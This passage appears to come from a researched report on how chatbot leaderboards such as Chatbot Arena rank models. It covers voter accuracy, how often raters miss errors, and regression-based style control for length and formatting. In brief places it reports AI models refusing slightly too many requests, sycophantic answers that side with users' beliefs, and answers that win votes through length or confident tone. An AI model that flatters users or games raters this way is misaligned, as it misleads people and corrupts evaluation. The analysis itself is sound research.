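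Sometimes no single score per model can represent the results. For example, a third of prompts might ask for stories, a third for proofs and a third for code. On stories, model A always beats model B, and both always beat model C. On proofs the order is B, C, A, and on code it is C, A, B. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score and predict that every match is even. Frauen and colleagues cite such cycles as one reason Bradley–Terry rankings can be wrong.

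### Arena's category rankings in late 2026

Arena's rankings of the leading models are fairly similar for creative writing and mathematics. On 22 November 2026, eleven models were in the top 15 of both.

The order within the top 15 differs. Claude Fable 5.2 was first on creative writing, four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, but tenth on mathematics, 28 points behind it. That is a swing of 32 points. However, new models often have few votes in a single category. On Arena's leaderboard for hard prompts, a model with 1,022 votes has an interval of ±19 points. If all four scores here were that uncertain, chance could produce a swing of up to about 38 points.

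Larger differences appear further down. The table shows the ranks of several older models among the more than 400 on each leaderboard.

| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Mathematics | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 71 | 160 | 135 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 101 | 92 | 167 | 128 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 61 | 104 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 108 | 145 | 74 | 114 |
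| o3 | 119 | 149 | 90 | 142 |
| o4-mini | 185 | 204 | 139 | 192 |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from OpenAI, rank 12 places apart overall, but GPT-4.5 ranks 74 places higher than GPT-5.2 on creative writing and 86 places lower on mathematics.

A rough calculation suggests that this reversal is not just chance. On Arena's overall leaderboard, the models in 71st and 145th place are 41 points apart, and those in 74th and 160th are 50 points apart. If scores in the two categories are spaced similarly, GPT-4.5 leads by about 41 points on creative writing and trails by about 50 on mathematics.

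GPT-4.5 has 14,547 votes overall. If these follow Arena's average mix of prompts, about 2,400 are on creative writing and 1,100 on mathematics. On the hard-prompt leaderboard, models with around 2,400 votes have intervals of about ±12 points, and those with around 1,100 have intervals of about ±19. Even if GPT-5.2's scores were equally uncertain, the difference between the two models would have an interval of about ±17 points on creative writing and ±27 on mathematics, both smaller than the estimated gaps.

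Rankings again differ between mathematics and software. OpenAI's o3 ranks 90th on mathematics but 142nd on software, close to its 149th place on creative writing. Different models can lead even on different programming tasks. On 4 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the HTML category of Arena's separate competition for building web apps by 18 points. It was not among the top 15 for software in the text rankings of 22 November. However, the two competitions have different voters and tasks, and a new model's text score may be based on few votes.

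Presentation could account for some of these reversals. One set of ranks can't show whether GPT-4.5 does better on creative writing because of what it writes or how its answers look. Comparing each category's ranks with and without the style control that LMSYS (2024) introduced would help test this.

Llama 3 70B no longer shows the advantage that LMSYS reported in 2024. It now ranks 303rd on creative writing and 301st on mathematics, below Claude 3 Opus and the three GPT-4 Turbo versions on both. Its overall score is 1277 and Claude 3 Opus's is 1322, which implies that it should win about 44% of votes between the two, whereas it won 51% in the 2024 analysis.

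The models are the same, but the votes and opponents have changed, and the scoring method may have too. Arena's creative-writing category is also narrower than the open-ended prompts in the original analysis, so Llama 3 could still have an advantage on brainstorming that these ranks don't show.

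## How much correctness decides a vote

GPT-4.5 ranks 86 places below GPT-5.2 on mathematics, but this is evidence that it is worse at mathematics only if Arena's voters value correct answers and can recognize them. One voter may see that an answer gets the last line of a calculation wrong and still vote for it because it explains the method better. Another may care only about the correct result but be unable to work it out, and choose the answer that looks more careful.

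Both failures lower the correct answer's share of the votes, so the share alone can't show which one occurred. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and voters detect which with probability *d*. Those who detect it vote for it with probability *v*. The rest choose on other grounds, such as tone or layout, which favour the correct answer half the time. The correct answer then wins this share of the votes:

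*d* × *v* + (1 − *d*) × 0.5

A 74% vote share for the correct answer could mean that voters detect it 48% of the time, always vote for it when they do, and split evenly when they don't. It could also mean that every voter detects it and about a quarter vote for the incorrect answer anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what raters know or what they ask raters to judge.

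### Mathematics prompts with a known answer

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, started with 8,035 mathematics prompts from Arena's 140k release and used GPT-5.2 to find 2,773 with a definite answer. They then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each judge whether the two replies to a prompt were correct, and kept the 2,143 cases where the two models agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was correct and the other wrong, and voters picked the correct one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong reply.

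Voters tended to make mistakes on complicated formulas and precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Few people can check these by eye, so voters probably missed errors more often than they noticed them and didn't care. The 74% figure excludes cases on which the judges disagreed, which may have included some of the hardest problems. If so, voters would do worse than 74% on mathematics as a whole.

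Both replies were correct in 67% of these cases, so correctness couldn't decide most of the votes. When both were correct, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time. That is well below the 72.5% for the whole release, which suggests that many voters noticed the replies were equally good. But people will also pick a winner with almost no basis for choosing. More than 1,000 prompts in the release were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner in 79% of those cases.

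A small advantage in presentation can therefore outweigh a real advantage in accuracy. Suppose model A solves 90% of problems and model B solves 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is correct on 18% of problems and only B on 8%. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong. If voters always picked the correct answer when only one was correct, and split evenly on the rest, A would get 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 rating points. If they instead pick the correct answer 74% of the time when only one is correct, A's lead falls to about 17 points. If B's answers are also better presented and win 55% of the votes on the remaining problems, B leads by about 9 points.

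Votes on mathematics seem to follow accuracy to some extent. The model MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall in Jung and colleagues' data but first on mathematics, where it was fourth for accuracy.

### Accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10

Many answers are only partly correct, so Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, scored factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They combined the 128,317 English votes from Arena's 100k and 140k releases, which covered answers from 105 models. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored each answer after reading it with its prompt, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 meant that every checkable claim was correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allowed a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 meant that the answer was fundamentally wrong or made up.

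They then fitted a choice model to 90% of the votes and kept the rest to test its predictions. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula from models to individual answers, by giving each answer a value:

value = model effect + effects of 13 features − cost of inaccuracy

The model effect covers whatever voters consistently like or dislike about a model that the other two terms don't capture. The features are length and reading ease; the number of headings, bold passages and two kinds of list; whether the answer contains tables, emoji or links; and four measures of tone. These values replace the models' strengths in the formula. Voters can also choose a third option, "Both are bad", and a tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

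Fradkin and colleagues estimated from the votes how much each point of accuracy is worth, assuming only that a lower score never makes an answer more attractive. The table shows how often an answer scored 10 should beat an otherwise identical answer with a lower score. The figures are for an average prompt and a voter with average tastes.

| Score of the other answer | Cost of its inaccuracy | Win rate of the answer scored 10 |
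|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Voters penalize serious errors much more than small ones. An answer scored 7 for correctness beats one scored 3 in 73% of votes, a difference of about 1.01 in log-odds. The difference between 7 and 10 is only 0.29, or 50 rating points.

Accuracy has the largest effect of anything Fradkin and colleagues measured, but length can matter more when both answers are fairly accurate. With accuracy and everything else equal, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, a lead of about 68 points. Such an answer is roughly three times as long, judging by the spread of lengths in the data. Voters may partly be responding to substance, because the judge scored only accuracy and a longer answer with the same score may be more complete.

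The raw votes are less closely linked to accuracy. When two answers had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Many of these differences were small. When the scores fell in different bands (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10), the more accurate answer won 64% of the time.

### How reliable the accuracy scores are

These estimates rely on a language model to judge accuracy. To check its scores, Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score both answers in 1,400 battles. They estimate that the two judges would put 81% of all answers in the same band. High scores are common, so the judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.60, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

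The judges agreed about good answers much more than about middling ones. Claude put 91% of the answers that GLM scored high in the high band, but only 46% of those that GLM scored in the middle band in that same band. When neither judge tied the two answers in a battle, they agreed on which was more accurate 84% of the time.

Mistakes by the judge usually make accuracy look less important than it is. If voters choose the more accurate answer 70% of the time but the judge misidentifies that answer in one pair out of ten, the measured rate is 66%. Noise in the scores could therefore be part of the reason the difference between a 7 and a 10 is small.

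Voters may also miss small errors, or notice them and not mind. One answer in the validation data gave the correct 2023 and 2024 dates for China's college entrance examination, but wrongly added that it usually falls on the last weekend of June. It scored 5. Someone who only wanted the 2024 date could notice the mistake and still be satisfied. The choice model can't distinguish this voter from one who believed the whole answer.

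### Prompts on which accuracy counts for less

Fradkin and colleagues also found that how much inaccuracy hurts an answer's chance of winning depends on the prompt. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then used a statistical method called partial least squares to find the combinations of these numbers that best predict how winning answers differ from losing ones in length, formatting and tone, which gave each prompt three scores. The first score is highest for prompts where the winning answers are long and full of lists, bold text, tables and links.

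Each one-standard-deviation increase in this first score multiplies the penalty for inaccuracy by 0.58 and makes length more valuable. The win rates below come from the published estimates.

| First prompt score | 10 against 7 for accuracy | 7 against 3 for accuracy | Answer one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 62% | 85% | 56% |
| Average | 57% | 73% | 60% |
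| One standard deviation above average | 54% | 64% | 63% |

On prompts in the bottom row, roughly tripling an answer's length helps it win votes almost as much as raising its accuracy from 3 to 7.

The score depends only on which features winning answers tend to have, not on how subjective the prompt is, so this result doesn't show that correctness matters less on subjective prompts. The study's appendix doesn't list the prompts or topics that score high. A request for a holiday itinerary would probably score high, because people like an itinerary with headings and lists, while an equally subjective request for a love poem would probably score low. Among objective prompts, a request for a detailed comparison of two databases might score high and a request for the cube root of 27 might score low. Fradkin and colleagues had already sorted most of the prompts into seven topics, such as writing,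 coding and mathematics, so averaging the scores by topic would be one way to test these guesses.

The accuracy score also changes meaning on some subjective prompts, because when a creative prompt has nothing to verify, the judge scores the answer on whether it is consistent and follows the instructions. A low score may mean that a story ignored the requested ending, which any reader can notice, or that a history answer gave a false date, which few would recognise.

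Even among objective prompts, the 0.58 could reflect how well voters spot errors. Long answers contain more claims, so voters have more to check and may miss more errors. The judges have trouble with length too, putting answers in different bands 27% of the time in battles with very long prompts or answers, compared with 17% in other battles. If the scores are noisier on the prompts where long answers win, accuracy will seem to matter less there even if voters care about it just as much.

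### Errors that raters miss

Researchers can study detection more directly by planting errors or checking the answers themselves. Most of these experiments date from 2023, when models wrote much weaker answers than they do now.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) chose 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each type at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji then checked the answers by hand and added the intended errors where GPT-4 had left them out.

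Votes on all 5,280 ordered pairs came from 377 crowd workers and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. All held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions.

The table converts the resulting Elo scores into expected win rates for the correct answer, with ties as half a win.

| Judges | Long correct answer against a long one with one minor error | Long correct answer against a long one with several major errors | Short correct answer against a long one with several major errors |
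|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 52% | 59% | 42% |
| Experts | 54% | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 97% | 79% |
| Claude-1 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The crowd workers preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, even though some of the errors were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Doubting that advice takes no expertise, so many workers probably read carelessly, despite having to wait 20 seconds before answering. The experts' preference for correct answers may be stronger than the table suggests, because Elo scores start out equal and have only 200 votes in which to diverge.

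Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helps to separate the two conditions, because a worker who doesn't value accuracy in general can still report which answer is more accurate. But on accuracy alone, the crowd's scores were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors, which implies a win rate of 51% for the correct answers. The crowd failed to detect the errors, whether through lack of knowledge or effort. The experts did much better, though they weren't perfect.

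Tone can make errors harder to detect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers, who were encouraged to use Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors in the answers. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
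|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' rates are uncertain, since they checked only about 60 answers for each kind of instruction and knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance. Because the workers were looking specifically for factual errors, the gap must come from their failing to notice errors, not from how much they valued accuracy. So a confident tone may win votes both because people like it and because it stops them noticing mistakes.

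People can find more factual errors in an answer when it is poor in other ways. Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some answers paired with the wrong prompts. This should have made the answers less relevant but no less factual, yet the workers marked more factual errors in them.

Persuasive explanations can also mislead people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected it and explained why, and one that argued for it convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts using a model trained to predict human preferences. The workers hadn't stated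 the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their choices.

A small check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) suggests that people miss errors in ordinary conversations too. It covered 50 conversations, most of them about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. Many errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes.

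Evidence about code is more limited. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, and people preferred its answers to human ones 39% of the time. These figures don't show how often people preferred a faulty answer, since most of the answers they preferred could have been correct.

### What raters do with errors they can see

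People who can detect errors seem to care about them. When Wu and Aji asked their experts about accuracy alone, the scores were close to those from the experts' overall votes, so the experts seem to have given accuracy a lot of weight without being told to. Long correct answers, for example, scored 1180 for accuracy and 1162 overall.

Another test is to give raters the information they need. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters compared pairs of answers alongside the background material for the question. They called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct. That is close to the 74% for mathematics on Arena, where voters had no such help. But with so few comparisons, the true rate could be from 59% to 82%, and some of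 the disagreements may be the language model's mistakes.

Overall ratings can give factual errors too little weight. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another group rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first group had found them. The raters may have missed these errors, or may have seen them and thought a flawed answer was still better than none.

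Sharma and colleagues studied which features people prefer, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the vote. With the other features equal, people favoured truthful answers. They also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this match was consistently among the strongest predictors of the vote. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

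When people prefer answers that agree with them, it is hard to tell whether they care too little about correctness or fail to detect it. They may enjoy having their views confirmed and care less about the truth, or they may want the truth and sincerely believe that the answer they agree with is correct. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. This user may have valued accuracy highly and voted against those replies because they seemed false.

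### Crowd votes compared with experts

In the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena, LMSYS tested whether ordinary users' votes match those of people who check the facts. It used 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students then judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They used search engines to check claims and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

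The original voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles, so unrelated votes would often agree by chance. The last column of the table shows an estimate of this chance agreement, based on each rater's overall win rate for GPT-4 Turbo and assuming every vote picks a winner.

| Opponent | Raters compared | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
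|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Arena voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Arena voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arena voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arena voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

In one comparison, voters agreed with the expert no more often than chance would predict. The sample is small, so a difference of a few points means little, but the agreement is weaker evidence of careful voting than it first appears. The experts also disagreed with each other, which LMSYS attributed mainly to prompts with no single correct answer. It attributed the remaining gap between voters and experts mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

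More recent votes show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on models that search the web, compared users' votes with those of three experts on 100 samples. Excluding ties, users and experts agreed 68% of the time, where random voting would give 50%. The researchers don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, and they expected some disagreement because many prompts had no single right answer.

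LMSYS's voters and experts agreed about which model was better, although they often disagreed about individual answers. The voters gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the votes against Llama-2-13B, a lead of about 254 rating points. The experts gave it 87% and 89%, which are leads of about 329 and 370 points. Overlooked errors would narrow the lead in this way if they were equally easy to miss in both models' answers. If the weaker model also sounded more confident, overlooked errors could narrow the lead further or even reverse it.

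## How regression separates presentation from the rest of an answer

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model released in July 2024, ranked among the top few on Chatbot Arena, above models that most observers considered more capable. That summer, the Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at its battles with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed that GPT-4o-mini favoured lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. The ranking combined the effects of presentation, such as the lists, with those of substance, such as the refusals.

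LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced style control, which estimates how strong each model would be if all answers had the same length and formatting.

### Adding presentation to the formula

The ordinary regression has one column for each model. Style control adds four more, which record how the two answers in a battle differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Call these differences *z₁* to *z₄*, and give each one a coefficient, *g₁* to *g₄*. The formula becomes

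P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g₁z₁* + *g₂z₂* + *g₃z₃* + *g₄z₄*))

If the two answers match on all four features, every *z* is zero and only *a* − *b* remains. So *a* − *b* is the gap in strength between the models when their answers have the same length and formatting.

Suppose models A and B are compared 1,000 times, and their answers differ only in length and substance. In 800 comparisons, A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and A wins 62% of the time. In the other 200, B's answer is one standard deviation longer, and A wins 50% of the time. Overall, A wins 59.6% of the comparisons. Under the ordinary formula, that gives A a lead of 68 rating points.

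A win rate of 62% corresponds to log-odds of 0.49, and a win rate of 50% to log-odds of 0. So A's advantage in strength plus the effect of length is 0.49, and A's advantage minus the effect of length is 0, which means the advantage and the length effect are each about 0.245. At equal length, A should win 56% of the votes, a lead of 43 rating points. The other 25 points came from A's usually longer answers.

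The regression has to estimate the models' strengths and the length effect together. In this example the longer answer also won 59.6% of the time, so someone who ignored which model wrote each answer would estimate the length effect at 0.39 instead of 0.245. That estimate would be too high because it would attribute to length votes that A won because it was the better model.

The same problem affects attempts to predict votes from presentation alone. The blogger ascl1u tried this on about 98,000 battles from Arena's 140k release, using 11 features such as word count, bold text and hedging. The prediction scored 0.656, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Some of that success probably reflects which models write long, heavily formatted answers.

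### How to measure a difference in length

LMSYS measures the difference in length between two answers by dividing it by their combined length:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this gives 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20 / 60, or about 0.33, because one answer is twice as long. LMSYS uses the same formula for headers, bold passages and lists, then rescales each feature so that their coefficients can be compared.

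LMSYS cites *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) as a precedent. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The length-controlled version estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. It divides the difference in token count by the standard deviation of such differences and applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point extra length hardly changes the result.

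Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the technical report for another public leaderboard, uses the difference in tokens without either adjustment. The table compares the three measures, assuming a standard deviation of 400 tokens. The columns have different scales, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Lengths in tokens | Arena: difference divided by sum | AlpacaEval: hyperbolic tangent | Showdown: difference, in units of 400 tokens |
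|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 2,500 and 500 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The choice of measure matters most for models with unusually short or long answers. Arena's measure makes a large adjustment for a model that answers in 20 tokens when other models use 40, while the other two measures make almost none.

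### What style control changed on Arena

LMSYS found in its first fit that length had by far the largest coefficient. The table converts each coefficient into the expected win rate of an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on that feature, assuming the models are equally strong and the answers match on the other features.

| Feature | Coefficient | Expected win rate | Lead in rating points |
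|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

The win rate for length is a little below the 60% that Fradkin and colleagues estimated when they also held accuracy equal, but they used later votes and measured length and formatting differently.

When two features tend to occur together, a regression that leaves one out can attribute part of its effect to the other. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold passages from 0.019 to 0.056. Longer answers have room for more lists and bold text, so these coefficients included part of the effect of length. Leaving out the formatting features instead raised the length coefficient only slightly, from 0.249 to 0.267.

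Some models moved a long way in the rankings. Models that share a rank are tied.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and moved from fourth to third on hard prompts. On those prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

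Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. The adjustment to a model's score depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's answers differ on average from its rivals'. For example, a model whose answers are half a standard deviation longer on average loses about 22 points. Opus may have used unusually little formatting. Also, when the regression controls only for formatting, the coefficients include some of the effect of length.

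### Tone and emoji

Length and formatting leave out much of how an answer sounds. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of each model's replies to the regression. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the tone into five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive", and told it to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was happy or sad.

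The table gives the coefficients with and without length and formatting in the same regression.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones even with length and formatting held equal, but the effects were small compared with the length coefficient of 0.238. Emoji had almost no effect of their own.

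Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but the small regression coefficients imply that most of this advantage came from factors other than tone, such as the answers' length or the overall strength of the models that wrote them. Raw win rates can't separate these factors from tone, which is also why the raw win rate of longer answers overstated the effect of length in the example with models A and B.

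Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult.

When the regression controlled for tone, emoji and the original features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues intended to add the new controls to every leaderboard category.

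### Arena's default ranking

Style control began as an optional view of the leaderboard. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has been the default since May 2025. If the category rankings from November 2026 use this default view, they already adjust for the average effects of length and formatting. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-5.2 on creative writing would then probably have another cause, such as its tone or content.

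The default style control still seems to use only the original four features. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which announced the 140k release in July 2025, describes the style control data as counts of tokens and formatting. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the company has logged every change to its ranking method since July 2025, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), with entries up to 26 October, lists no addition of tone or emoji. Huang and colleagues also used the four features when they copied Arena's style control that month.

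The coefficients also seem to have changed little. LMArena found them "fairly stable" over time when it analysed its data in July 2025.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for things other than presentation. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through the conversation. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regressions for its text ranking and three other rankings. Arena says it uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because such terms are easy to add.

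### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's users talk to one model in a chat application, which occasionally asks them to compare that model's next reply with another model's. They don't see which model wrote which reply until they vote. The reply on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

Scale AI's regression controls for differences in length, formatting and loading time between answers. It also includes a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation. In the September 2025 ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first without the three presentation controls and fourth with them. Its answers were among the longest, and controlling for length alone moved it to fourth. GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

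People preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. Models that reason at length before answering are slow, and if the reasoning improves their answers, part of that improvement may appear in the regression as an effect of the delay. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. With all three controls, it was third.

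The control for formatting corrected for the way OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text when Scale AI requested answers through OpenAI's API. Scale AI showed users this text unchanged. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but adding the other controls returned it to ninth.

### New coefficients from RSI Arena

The RSI Arena experiment tested whether AI agents could train a useful chat model by themselves. Ten agents started from the same NVIDIA base model, and in October 2026 people voted blind on the ten resulting models. Each agent then received the votes on its model and had three days to improve it before a second round of voting. In both rounds, people also voted on NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model for comparison.

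Huang and colleagues estimated the coefficients separately for each round, using 795 votes from the first and 1,096 from the second. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 [−0.036, 0.370] | 0.394 [0.242, 0.559] | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.294 [0.118, 0.485] | 0.222 [0.065, 0.366] | 0.031 |
| Headers | −0.007 [−0.190, 0.174] | 0.117 [−0.016, 0.252] | 0.024 |
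| Bold passages | 0.223 [0.030, 0.445] | −0.007 [−0.162, 0.164] | 0.019 |

The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain why length appears to matter more than twice as much in the second round and why bold text seems to stop mattering. The combined effect is steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features should win 66% of votes in the first round and 67% in the second. The regression shows that longer, more formatted answers do better, but there are too few votes to tell how much each feature contributes.

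On Arena in 2024, the same combined advantage gave a win rate of only 58%, and lists had a much smaller effect. These differences could arise even if the voters had the same tastes, because each coefficient measures the effect of one standard deviation, and the size of a standard deviation depends on the models being compared. In the first round, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a median of 61 tokens per answer, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra wrote 519. When answers differ this much, one standard deviation covers a larger difference in length, so the coefficient will be larger even if voters react to each extra token in the same way.

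At the top of the first ranking, NVIDIA's model led the Astra-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161 before style control, but the two were nearly tied after it, at 1,094 and 1,095. Style control also shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten agents' models from 365 points to 208.

The DeepSeek-trained model gained 91 points from style control in the first round but still came last. By the second round, its median answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against NVIDIA's model after style control had shrunk from 207 points to 35. This deficit should hardly have changed if style control had removed the whole effect of length and the longer answers had contained nothing more of value. The longer answers probably included information that the short ones lacked, and the regression may also have corrected too little for extremely short answers.

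### What the regression assumes

The formula adds the effects together, so it assumes that a list helps a short answer as much as a long one. It also assumes that each further step in the length measure helps as much as the last, so it cannot represent an answer that voters find too long. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These figures show no sign of a limit, but they come from raw votes, and the longer answers may also have been better.

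A single coefficient also averages a feature's effect across all prompts. Suppose lists raise an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.3 when people ask for a travel itinerary and lower them by 0.3 when people ask for a poem. With equal numbers of each prompt, the estimated coefficient would be close to zero. A model that used lists in every answer would gain votes on itineraries and lose votes on poems, and style control would not correct for either effect.

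In August 2025, Arena noticed that presentation affected votes differently on its leaderboard for models that search the web than in ordinary chat. It made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default on that leaderboard while it studied the difference. Testing whether the effects also vary between subjective and objective prompts requires estimating coefficients for each kind.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its style only if that style varies. If A's answers had been one standard deviation longer in all 1,000 battles of the earlier example, and A had won 62% of them, the votes would show only that strength and length add up to 0.49. Any split between the two would fit equally well. Battles between other models could supply the length coefficient if length has the same effect in those battles. In practice, the estimate is possible because models write more on some prompts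 than on others.

This variation isn't random, however. A model may write more when it has more to contribute. In LMSYS's example, working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would then count part of the improvement as an effect of length. LMSYS described its analysis as observational for this reason and planned randomized trials of length and formatting. Whether an adjusted score is a better measure of quality depends partly on how common such cases are.

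Refusals could also distort the estimate, because they are usually short. If voters dislike refusals, the regression may attribute some of that dislike to the answers' short length, and so raise the score of a model that often refuses. LMSYS suggested adding words associated with refusal as a feature, but they are not among the four features it used. Some of the Claude models' rise in 2024 may therefore have come from the regression compensating for their refusals.

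## Whether presentation counts more on subjective prompts

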